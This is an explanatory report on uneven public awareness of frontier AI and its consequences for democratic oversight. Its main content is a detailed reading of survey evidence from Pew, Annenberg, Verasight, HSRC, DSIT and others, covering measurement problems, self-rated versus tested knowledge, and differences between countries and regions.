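# Uneven Public Awareness of Frontier AI and Democratic Oversight

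## Frontier AI and how a democracy oversees it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write, program, answer questions and help with research, whereas most older AI systems did a single job, such as filtering spam. A few companies build the leading systems, including OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a democracy, control over these companies and their users belongs to bodies that answer to the public: elected assemblies, regulators, courts and police. But public awareness of AI is uneven. Some people follow each new model, while others tell pollsters they have heard nothing about AI. Survey research can only partly answer whether these differences weaken the public's control over AI, because the answer also depends on how democracies work.

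### What counts as frontier AI

Fierce Network, a trade news site, defines frontier AI as the most powerful models available at a given moment, so a model that qualified two years ago may be ordinary now. This report also includes strong systems that developers have but the public cannot use, because they matter for oversight too.

Lawmakers need a firmer definition, since a company has to know whether a duty applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that government and industry mostly agree that the law should put the most advanced systems in a category of their own. They use different terms for it, which do not mean quite the same thing. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose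 AI models with systemic risk". According to the American think tank Third Way, most laws on the subject define the category by compute, the number of computing operations that go into training a model. Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Third Way thinks that catching the worrying capabilities matters more than finding the technically correct definition.

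The leading systems of late 2026 write software, assist scientists and act as agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Their developers have been most openly worried about computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to a closed group of partners. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) relays the company's judgement that AI could by then beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that field, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no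 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of "Model 2", which the company describes as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks but does not intend to release. Ordinary use of AI has also grown enormously. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese relay of a Bloomberg report. The number of actual people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a problem that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) raises.

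A person can use AI every day and still know nothing about frontier AI. Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays for it, and the public cannot use Model 2 even by paying. People can learn about such a system only if the developer discloses it, a journalist writes about it, or a government tester publishes a finding.

### The steps of oversight

Even the developers accept, at least on paper, that the public should make the final decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for an American federal law, holds that representative government should decide how society manages the risks. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want one national framework instead of scattered rules. In practice, the public's influence depends on several steps. People notice an issue, form a view and express it by voting, answering a poll, writing to a representative or taking part in a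 consultation. Officials then act, which may mean passing a law, funding an agency or deciding to leave things alone. Police, courts and regulators enforce any resulting rules and report what they find.

The reports matter because they give people something new to notice. For example, in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published its first public overview of two years of testing, on subjects that included cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the overview as an accessible summary meant to cut through hype and misinformation.

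An invented case shows how each step can fail. Suppose a gang uses an advanced AI model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's booking software, then locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom. Patients notice that their appointments have vanished. If they have never heard that AI can find such flaws, they see only a computer breakdown. Those who think further blame the hospital for buying cheap software, which is reasonable but leaves out the model and the company that built it. They write to their member of parliament asking for better hospital computers, and nobody asks who should have access to such models. The member votes for the computers and sees no demand for rules on AI developers. The police record an ordinary computer intrusion because the officer did not think to ask about AI and the form has no box for it. The official figures for that year therefore show no crimes in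 which the offender used AI, so the public cannot learn from them that such crimes occur.

The failure is only partial, because better hospital computers would still do some good. A single security analyst could also correct the whole sequence by tracing the attack to an AI model and telling a newspaper, even if no patient had ever heard of frontier AI. The main dispute is over how much oversight depends on a widely informed public and how much it depends on a few informed people in the right positions.

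### The argument from uneven awareness

Awareness, in survey research, means having heard or read about something, as people themselves report it. The case for worrying about its uneven spread rests on four premises:

1. Awareness of frontier AI is very uneven.
2. The gaps are not closing fast enough.
3. People who know little of a matter cannot form or voice views that guide policy well, so officials hear too much from the better informed.
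4. Oversight depends on those views and on institutions that recognise harm.

Uneven public awareness of frontier AI both weakens oversight and skews it. If everyone were equally ignorant of frontier AI, oversight would be weak but would favour no group of citizens over another. Oversight becomes skewed when some groups know more than others and officials mistake those groups' views for the views of the public.

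There is plenty of evidence that public awareness of AI is uneven, which makes uneven awareness of frontier AI likely but does not measure it. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions, surveyed adults in 25 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, against 12% in Kenya. However, the question was about AI in general, and respondents may have had almost anything in mind. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 what kind of AI they thought of first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Someone who knew about AI mainly from films could therefore have truthfully answered "a lot".

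One objection to the second premise is that awareness and use are spreading quickly and some groups have already caught up. The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that similar shares of American men and women now use chatbots. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a newer Pew survey of 37 countries that also finds growing awareness. But average awareness can rise without the gaps between groups narrowing. Park finds that men still use chatbots more often than women do, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that adoption still varies widely in a Gallup survey, also of 37 countries. Whether awareness is spreading "fast enough" is most naturally judged against the pace at which companies and governments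 are making decisions that will be hard to undo.

Many researchers who study voting dispute the third premise. They argue that poorly informed people can borrow the judgement of parties, groups and experts they trust, and so reach much the same view as they would with more information. Another problem is that the third premise concerns what people know, while the first concerns what they have heard, and someone can hear a lot about AI and be wrong about most of it.

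The reply to the fourth premise is that specialist bodies can test models, demand information and punish breaches whether or not the public has heard of them.

The premises are not equally important. If the second is false, the problem is temporary, though laws passed in the meantime may last for decades. If the third is false, gaps in voters' awareness matter much less, but a police force that cannot recognise a cloned voice or a forged video still fails victims of crime. That part of the fourth premise does not depend on the others and needs evidence from police work.

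### How to read a survey

Much of the evidence on awareness comes from polls. Pew's American survey of February 2026, with 5,119 respondents, shows how a careful one works.

A poll can represent a country if it uses a random sample, meaning that the pollster selects people by chance and nearly everyone could be selected. Pew recruits its panel by choosing home addresses at random. Anyone online can join an opt-in poll, and PBS, the American public broadcaster, warns that the people who choose to join may not resemble the population. People selected at random can still decline to answer, though. In its account of the survey's methods, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 12% of those it first approached responded, 74% of these agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began, and 87% of the panel members it then sampled completed the survey. Multiplied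 together, these rates come to about 3%.

The main remedy is weighting, in which the pollster counts some answers more than others until the sample matches the population. Adults under 30 gave 723 of the 5,119 interviews, or about 14%. If they make up 20% of all adults, each of their answers must count for 20/14, or roughly 1.4. Pew adjusts for many traits at once, including education, voting and how often people use the internet. Internet use matters here because, in every country in the 2025 survey, people who were online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68% of them had, against 26% of everyone else. A sample with too many heavy internet users would therefore make a country look better informed than it is. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in technology news among people who agree to take surveys.

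The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at one half and 1,067 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value. For 5,119 people the formula gives 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6 because weighting makes estimates vary more. The finding that 48% of Americans had heard a lot about AI therefore puts the true figure between about 46% and 50%.

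Smaller groups have wider margins of error, 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.0 for those aged 65 and over. The difference between two separate groups has a wider margin than either group alone, equal to the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For these two groups, that is √(4.3² + 3.0²), or about 5.2 points, so a four-point gap between young and old in this survey could easily be due to chance.

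Pew found that 47% of respondents were highly aware of AI in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026, but between the two surveys it dropped a sentence explaining what AI is. The margin of error doesn't account for changes in question wording. The one-point rise is too small to be meaningful anyway, but chance can't explain the 22-point rise since 2022.

Across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, the median share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 34%, the middle value when the countries are ranked. Each country counts once, so India, with 1.4 billion people, has the same weight as Greece, with about ten million. The median therefore does not measure the share of the world's population that has heard a lot about AI.

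A gap between two groups is usually given in percentage points, one percentage minus the other. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over, a gap of 38 points. In Kenya the figures were 14% and 7%, a gap of 7 points. Japan's gap is more than five times as wide in points, but the ratio is about the same, since the younger group in both countries was about twice as likely as the older group to have heard a lot.

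## What surveys measure when they ask about awareness

The figures for Japan and Kenya come from a question about how much people had heard or read about AI. Pollsters also ask whether people have heard of a particular product, whether they use it and how confident they feel with it. More rarely, they test whether people know what AI can do. Reports of the results often confuse these measures. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April how often they used any form of AI. It found that 81% had used it at some point and 18% used it daily, but YouGov wrote in a heading of its own report that more than four in five used it every day.

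### Five different measures

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of Americans covered most of the five. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight measured awareness of named products by asking 1,690 American adults to tick the AI tools they had heard of. Tests of knowledge are harder to find. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed one from August 2025, in which the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots.

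| Measure | Question, in substance | Result among US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard of AI | How much have you heard or read about AI? | 96% at least a little | Pew Research Center |
| Having heard of a named product | Which of these AI tools have you heard of? | ChatGPT 90%, Claude 51% | Verasight |
| Use | Do you ever use an AI chatbot? | 49% yes | Pew Research Center |
| Confidence | How confident are you in your ability to use chatbots? | 18% extremely or very | Pew Research Center |
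| Knowing what it can do | What does it mean when AI "hallucinates"? | 51% knew that it makes things up | Mishra |

Pew also asked about chatbots, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and 87% of adults had heard at least a little about them. That leaves at least about 9% who had heard of AI but not of chatbots.

Many more people know an AI product's name than use it. About half of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, but only 9% of those who knew any AI tool had used Claude in the previous 30 days. In three surveys in March and April, the research institute Epoch AI (2026), working with the pollster Ipsos, found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of American adults had used it in the past week.

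People also use AI without seeking it out. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Only 49% said they use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults report reading AI summaries but not using a chatbot.

The share of people who "use AI" therefore depends heavily on the question. In the month when Pew found 49% using chatbots, 63% of respondents to a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (2026) said they had used AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that began in the same week as Pew's, found that about 83% had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Pew and Annenberg both choose respondents at random, so the 34-point difference is probably due more to wording than to sampling. "Interacting with AI" can include reading a search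 summary or using a phone's voice assistant.

Far fewer adults feel highly confident with chatbots than use them. Of all adults, 18% feel highly confident. Among users, 37% do, while 16% are not too confident or not at all confident. It is easy to confuse percentages of users with percentages of all adults. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but Pew found that 42% of all adults do, and 86% of users.

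Using a chatbot also doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. In the survey that Mishra reanalysed, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 28% knew that a chatbot composes its answer by predicting which words should come next, and 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. Among regular users, the last two figures were 27% and 44%. (Marking the database answer wrong is a little harsh, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.) When asked about hallucination, 49% of users answered correctly, compared with 52% of people who never use chatbots, a difference well within the margin of error.

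Experience does help with some questions. Frequent users were more likely to know that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, which 39% of all respondents knew. When YouGov asked what "LLM" stands for, 41% of daily AI users and 34% of all respondents correctly answered "large language model", the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Some questionnaires put several of these measures on one scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public, and asked members of the public to tick every description that fitted their experience with AI. The options ran from 0 for never having heard of AI, through 2 for closely following AI news and 3 for having tried a current model, up to 6 for extensive experience in research or development. If an analyst took each person's highest number, someone who had tried a current model once would rank above someone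 who had closely followed AI news for years but never tried one.

### What people think of as AI

Respondents to a question about "AI" have to decide for themselves what AI is. In Pew's survey, 29% thought first of chatbots, 7% of images and videos, and 6% of generative AI or large language models, so 42% thought of software that produces text or pictures. Only 8% thought of robots and science fiction. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of a type, 3% named search engines, 1% named scams or impersonation, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

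People may know more about AI than their first association suggests. A programmer who thinks of ChatGPT first may work with agents all day. But the answers do show that few people think first of the kinds of system that most worry frontier developers. The 48% of Americans who said they had heard a lot about AI are an upper limit on high awareness of frontier AI, because anyone who has heard a lot about frontier AI has also heard a lot about AI. The true share could be far lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the general question.

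### How self-reports go wrong

People sometimes claim to have heard of things that do not exist, and pollsters check for this by including an invented name in a list. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters in March which of eleven technology companies they had heard of. One of the eleven, Moros, was fictional, and 1.8% claimed to know it. An error of that size hardly matters for OpenAI, which 74% recognised, but it could matter more for xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which only 15% recognised. If false claims were as common for xAI as for Moros, they would make up about an eighth of that 15%. False claims may be even more common for real names that sound familiar, but a single invented name cannot show whether they are.

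A harder problem is that nobody defines "a lot". A software engineer may compare herself with her colleagues and answer "a little", while her neighbour answers "a lot" after seeing three television items about AI. People's ratings of their own knowledge have the same weakness. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* combined a questionnaire for health staff with interviews and found signs of inflated self-assessment in 6 of the 13 interview sources. Many people who reported "high knowledge" of AI had a popular-science understanding of it.

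The same person's standard can also shift. Annenberg asked 1,240 people how much they had heard, then asked them again about four months later. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.56, which means that one set accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. Some people had heard more by the summer, but the share who said they had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. Since the total amount a person has heard can't fall, part of the change must come from how people judged or remembered what they had heard. Answers about how often people used AI were steadier, with a correlation of 0.66.

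The answer options also affect how much awareness a survey finds. Pew offers "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". Annenberg offers five options, including "a moderate amount", which 34% of its respondents chose in February and March. Another 45% chose "a great deal" or "a lot", close to the 48% who told Pew "a lot", but only 18% chose "a little", compared with 48% in Pew's survey. The middle option seems to have drawn mostly people who would otherwise have said "a little". Annenberg counts "a moderate amount" as high awareness, which brings its total to 78% of Americans. The definition used here includes only "a lot" or more, which gives 45%.

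Finally, pollsters change their questions. The sentence that Pew dropped in 2026 described AI as designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Those examples suit a voice assistant better than ChatGPT, and a respondent who knew AI only as a chatbot might have answered differently after reading them. Pollsters can measure such effects by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half different wording. Verasight did this in June with a question about a bill to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor and 69% when it named no sponsor. With about 845 people in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

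### Self-rated and tested knowledge

People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for testing it. Several research teams have had the same people rate themselves and take a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three such studies of German-speaking adults. The correlation between self-rating and test score was 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The combined correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.16. At 0.055, self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in scores.

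A bad test probably doesn't explain this result. The middle study used AICOS, a 51-question test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) that covers areas such as using, recognising and understanding AI, and thinking about its ethics. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another AI test, so the two tests measured something in common that the self-ratings missed. Earlier research on other kinds of knowledge had also often found weak links between self-ratings and test scores.

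Verí is cautious about the three studies, which all come from one research programme and use versions of one self-rating questionnaire. The largest has 77% of the weight, and its published correlation and significance level are inconsistent with each other. Without it, the combined correlation rises to 0.107, but the confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, so it includes strong correlations in either direction.

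*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat stronger link between self-ratings and test scores. The researchers invited more than 2,000 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, and 288 completed both measures. The teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". In the test they had to choose, for instance, which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The twelve correlations between four kinds of self-rating and three kinds of test score ran from 0.07 to 0.24, so even the strongest accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

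Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but scored less well, and a group of 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. When they analysed teachers with and without earlier AI training separately, they found a group that mildly overrated itself only among the trained teachers. A short course may raise confidence faster than skill, but a survey taken at a single time cannot establish that.

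None of these studies tested whether people who have heard "a lot" about AI know more than people who have heard "a little". They might, since people can probably judge how much they have heard more easily than how skilled they are, and those who have heard nothing can hardly know much. But the evidence rules out using self-reports in place of tests. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they felt they knew about AI, 45% said a great deal or a good amount, well above the 28% who could say how a chatbot produces its answers in the survey that Mishra reanalysed.

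### Awareness of frontier AI

There is little evidence on frontier AI specifically, and nearly all of it is American. Most of it measures whether people recognize developers' names. Of the registered voters Alvarez and colleagues surveyed in March 2026, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% of xAI. Google, which also develops frontier models but is far better known for other things, was familiar to 96%.

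More people recognise AI products than the companies that make them. In Verasight's June survey, 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Grok. The Grok figure is more than three times the share who recognised its developer, xAI, in Alvarez and colleagues' March survey. Small differences between the two surveys mean little, because the March survey included only registered voters. DeepSeek is the name of both a company and its model, yet 42% recognised it in one survey and 31% in the other. The gap between Grok and xAI is too large to explain in that way. Many Americans seem to know the chatbot without knowing who makes it, which matters if oversight is supposed to apply to the maker.

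Anthropic is the most useful case, because it has openly withheld models from the public. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the United States. Still, about half of Americans have not heard of it, and half of the 2,000 adults in Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) were not familiar with its chief executive. People can also recognise the name while knowing little about the company. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask how people had come across each company, so a voter who had seen Anthropic in a headline about the Department of Defense would count the same as one who had read about its models.

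Only one of these surveys came close to asking about a particular frontier system. In June, Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, while the two were in dispute over one. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The true share of people unfamiliar with it is probably higher, since some who picked a side may have done so because they generally favor government or business. More than half the public, then, did not know enough to judge a dispute over the kind of decision that oversight of frontier AI involves. A single survey question about one dispute can't show whether this is typical.

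There is even less evidence about whether people know the terms that specialists use. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Neither term appears in the 2026 questions that Pew, Annenberg and Verasight published. None of the three asked whether people knew that developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Verasight did ask about companies' "most powerful AI systems", and 89% wanted developers to publish the safety tests of such systems. But people can support testing without having heard of any system that needs it.

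Surveys also provide little evidence about what people believe current systems can do. In a small poll of 353 adults, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* (2025) found that 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions and 47% thought it did not. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an intention, so nobody can mark these answers right or wrong. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but their answers depend on what they had expected. In Verasight's June survey, 90% were at least somewhat concerned about AI being used for large cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and power grids. The question does not distinguish people who worry about this as a distant possibility from those who worry because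 they know that current models can find software flaws.

A better survey would ask about specific recent events, such as a developer's decision not to release a model. It would include an invented event to catch false claims of awareness, and ask everyone who said they had heard of a real one a factual question about it. None of this is difficult or expensive, and pollsters already use each technique on other subjects.

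### What the public and experts expect

People sometimes cite comparisons of the public with AI experts as evidence of how little the public knows. Pew published the best-known comparison in April 2025, using surveys from 2024. The Next Web reports that 17% of the public and 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and that 23% of the public and 73% of the experts expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

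These large differences are in expectations, not knowledge. Nobody yet knows how AI will have affected jobs by the 2040s, so the experts' answers can't be treated as the correct ones. The experts may be right, but people who have chosen to work on AI may also be more hopeful about it than their knowledge warrants, and understanding how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on labour markets.

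Pew's 2026 survey provides rough evidence on whether hearing more about AI brings people's views closer to those of experts. Among Americans who had heard a lot, 20% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little and 10% of those who had heard nothing. Even those who had heard a lot were much closer to other Americans than to the experts, and 39% of them expected AI to be bad for society. The groups differed more in whether they had a view at all. Half of those who had heard nothing were not sure what to expect, compared with 16% of those who had heard a little and 8% of those who had heard a lot. The group that had heard nothing contained only 127 people, which gives a margin of error of 10 points. People who hear a lot about AI also differ from others in age and income, so awareness may not be the cause of these differences in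 opinion.

### Why a free chatbot is a poor guide to the strongest systems

Companies usually reserve their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for paying customers. But even a user with access to one may never notice how strong it is. An ordinary model can suggest a decent recipe, and a much better model's recipe will be about as good. The difference shows in long and difficult work, such as searching a large program for security flaws, which few people ask of a chatbot. Looking things up is by far the most common use in Pew's survey, and 31% of chatbot users use one less often than several times a week. Many people are also unwilling to try more advanced uses. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI agent shop for them at all, so they are unlikely to see for themselves how well agents work. A user who sees a free chatbot make a silly mistake may even conclude that AI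 is not capable enough to be dangerous.

Records of what people do online support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on people's memories or on what each person counts as "a lot". Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI-written summary that month, but visits to pages that dealt with AI in any depth were relatively rare. The records are now more than a year and a half old, and they leave out television and conversation, where some people may have learned more.

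## Differences between countries and regions

Pew's 25-country survey is the best source for comparing awareness between countries, because Pew asked everyone the same question and reached people who are not online. Between January and April 2025, Poushter and colleagues surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States. They surveyed people by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. The American figures come from 5,023 members of Pew's own panel, who answered in June.

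Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of respondents said they had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. The table lists nine of these countries, from the highest share answering "a lot" to the lowest.

| Country | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0% |
| France | 52% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% |
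| Australia | 44% | 53% | 3% | 0% |
| Spain | 30% | 56% | 14% | 0% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 34% | 6% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 4% |

Countries rank differently depending on which answer is compared. Japan had the largest share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI, but ten other countries had a smaller share who had heard nothing. Spain and South Africa tie on high awareness, but the share who had never heard of AI was more than twice as large in South Africa. India's figures are the least certain because 19% of respondents gave no answer, a larger share than had heard a lot. If everyone who gave no answer had heard nothing, India's figure for "nothing at all" would be 54% instead of 35%.

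Like the American figures, these are only upper limits on the share of people who are highly aware of frontier AI. The gap between Japan and Kenya in awareness of frontier AI could be much smaller than 41 points, because few people in either country had heard a lot about it.

### How much national income explains

People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI. The correlation between GDP per capita and the share of people who had heard a lot was 0.81, so income accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between countries. In the United States, where GDP per capita is about $86,000, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya, where it is about $2,200.

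Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between middle-income and high-income countries. In all nine middle-income countries, 30% of adults or fewer had heard a lot. Of the 16 high-income countries, only Spain and South Korea were that low. Among the high-income countries, income predicts awareness much less well. The United States has the highest GDP per capita of the 25, but high awareness was more common in Japan, France and Germany. France and Spain, neighbours with fairly similar economies, differ by 22 percentage points. Japan and South Korea have about the same GDP per capita but differ by 32.

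South Korea's low figure is mostly due to older people. Only 6% of those aged 50 and over had heard a lot, compared with 52% of adults under 35, the same share as among young Spaniards.

The effects of income are also hard to separate from those of interview method, because Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries and by phone in most of the rich ones. If people who agree to a phone interview follow the news more closely than people who hang up, the figures for rich countries are too high. Israel is the only rich country where Pew interviewed face to face. Its 36% is lower than in most rich countries but higher than in any middle-income country, so interview method probably explains at most part of the gap, though this inference rests on a single country.

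### South Africa with and without the internet

South Africa has a second good survey to check Pew's against. *Beyond the hype* (2025), by Junck, Maliti and colleagues, reports on AI questions in the 2024/25 round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the country's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC) has run every year since 2003. Two of the researchers also describe the work in *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), published in The Conversation. Fieldworkers interviewed over 3,000 people aged 16 and over in towns and rural areas across all nine provinces. People could answer in their preferred official language. For an earlier survey on science, the HSRC team interviewed people at home for an hour, a method that does not depend on people having a phone or internet connection.

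In the survey, 37% of respondents had never heard of AI, 36% had heard of it but knew very little about it, and the remaining 27% felt they knew more.

Pew's South African results are close to those of the HSRC survey. In Pew's interviews, 34% had heard nothing about AI and 61% had heard at least a little, compared with 63% who had heard of AI in the HSRC survey. The three-point difference between Pew's 34% and the HSRC's 37% who had not heard of AI could be chance, because Pew's samples outside the United States averaged about 1,180 people, and the margin of error on the difference is at least three points for samples of these sizes. Pew also read out a one-sentence explanation of AI before asking, which may have reminded a few people that they had heard of it, and 6% of its respondents gave no answer.

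At the top of the scale, the two surveys measured different things. In Pew's survey, 30% had heard "a lot" about AI, while in the HSRC's, 27% claimed more than a little knowledge of it. Someone who had seen dozens of posts about AI but understood none could truthfully have told Pew "a lot" and told the HSRC that they knew very little. The similar percentages are therefore not evidence that the surveys describe the same kind of people.

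Surveys of South Africans who are online give very different results from surveys of the whole population. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* covers a 21-country Ipsos poll for Google, in which 55% of South African respondents had used generative AI in the past year, up from 45% in 2023. The headline specifies the online population, but parts of the article refer simply to "South Africans". iAfrica, a news site, later dropped the distinction and reported that 70% of adults in South Africa had used an AI chatbot, 25 points more than in 2023. The 2023 figure was 45% of people online, so the 70% must also describe people online.

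The 70% figure is very unlikely to describe all adults. If 37% had never heard of AI, at most 63% could knowingly have used it, though awareness may have risen since, and a person can use a chatbot without knowing the term "AI". If three-quarters of South African adults are online and nobody else uses AI, the 55% in the earlier survey would be 41% of all adults.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for how far an online survey exaggerates awareness:

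error = share of people offline × (awareness online − awareness offline).

*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), combined an online sample of 4,947 adults with a small phone sample of people who make very little use of digital technology. In the online sample, 96% had heard of AI, compared with 85% of the phone sample, a gap of 11 points. DSIT (2026) found that 5% of UK adults had not used the internet in the past three months. An online survey would therefore overstate British awareness of AI by about half a point (0.05 × 11), which is negligible.

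Leaving out people who are offline would matter a great deal in much of Africa. *Africa's digital divide is closing* (van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025) reports that an average of 46% of adults across 39 countries never used the internet, based on 53,444 face-to-face interviews by the research network Afrobarometer. If the gap in awareness were 11 points, as in Britain, an online survey would overstate awareness by 5 points. But the gap is probably wider where AI is less familiar. In Britain in 2022 it was 24 points, because only 65% of the phone sample had heard of AI, and a gap of that size would make the error 11 points. The Afrobarometer interviews took place between late 2021 and mid-2023, and internet use in Africa was rising fast, so the error today should be somewhat smaller.

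The formula also assumes that an online survey represents everyone who is online. People who join survey panels may use the internet far more than someone who checks messages on a borrowed phone. If so, the error is larger.

### Town, country and region

National averages hide large differences within countries, but few surveys of awareness have enough respondents to measure them. For Africa, the closest evidence is on who owns the devices through which people might hear of AI. Van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues report that 64% of city dwellers and 32% of rural people owned a smartphone, while 45% of city dwellers and 20% of rural people lived in a household where someone owned a computer. City dwellers' lead in computer ownership was largest in Gabon, at 55 percentage points, while rural people were slightly ahead in Mauritius. Rural Africans have probably heard less about AI than urban ones,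 although radio and conversation reach people without smartphones.

The UK has better regional data because its samples are large. DSIT's 2026 survey covered 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses, with paper questionnaires sent to some who might not answer online. It found that 97% of adults were at least aware of AI, so regions can differ very little in whether people have heard of it, but they do differ in how much people use it. In London, 69% had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 51% in North East England.

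In the 2024 tracker, 25% of Londoners said they could explain AI in detail, a higher share than in any other region. DSIT thinks this is probably because so many technology companies are in the capital. But London also has an unusually large share of young people and graduates, who report more familiarity with AI wherever they live, and this could explain much of the difference.

People in Scotland and in Yorkshire and the Humber were less likely to say they knew how developers use data to train AI, even after DSIT's regression analysis allowed for age, sex, education and social class. The UK's nations differed in a similar way on use at work, with 29% of people in England and Northern Ireland using chatbots for their jobs at least monthly, against 21% in Wales and 20% in Scotland. All of these answers are self-reported, so some of the differences may reflect how confident people are.

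### Whether use follows awareness

Across rich and poor countries, AI use is generally higher where more people have heard of it. This pattern does not hold within Europe, which suggests that something other than a lack of awareness keeps people there from using AI.

*Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports on a 2025 household survey of people aged 16 to 74, 33% of whom had used generative AI in the previous three months. Denmark had the highest share in the EU at 48%, followed by Estonia and Malta at 47%. Romania had the lowest at 18%, followed by Italy at 20%. Yet 45% of Italians had told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, well above the 25-country median.

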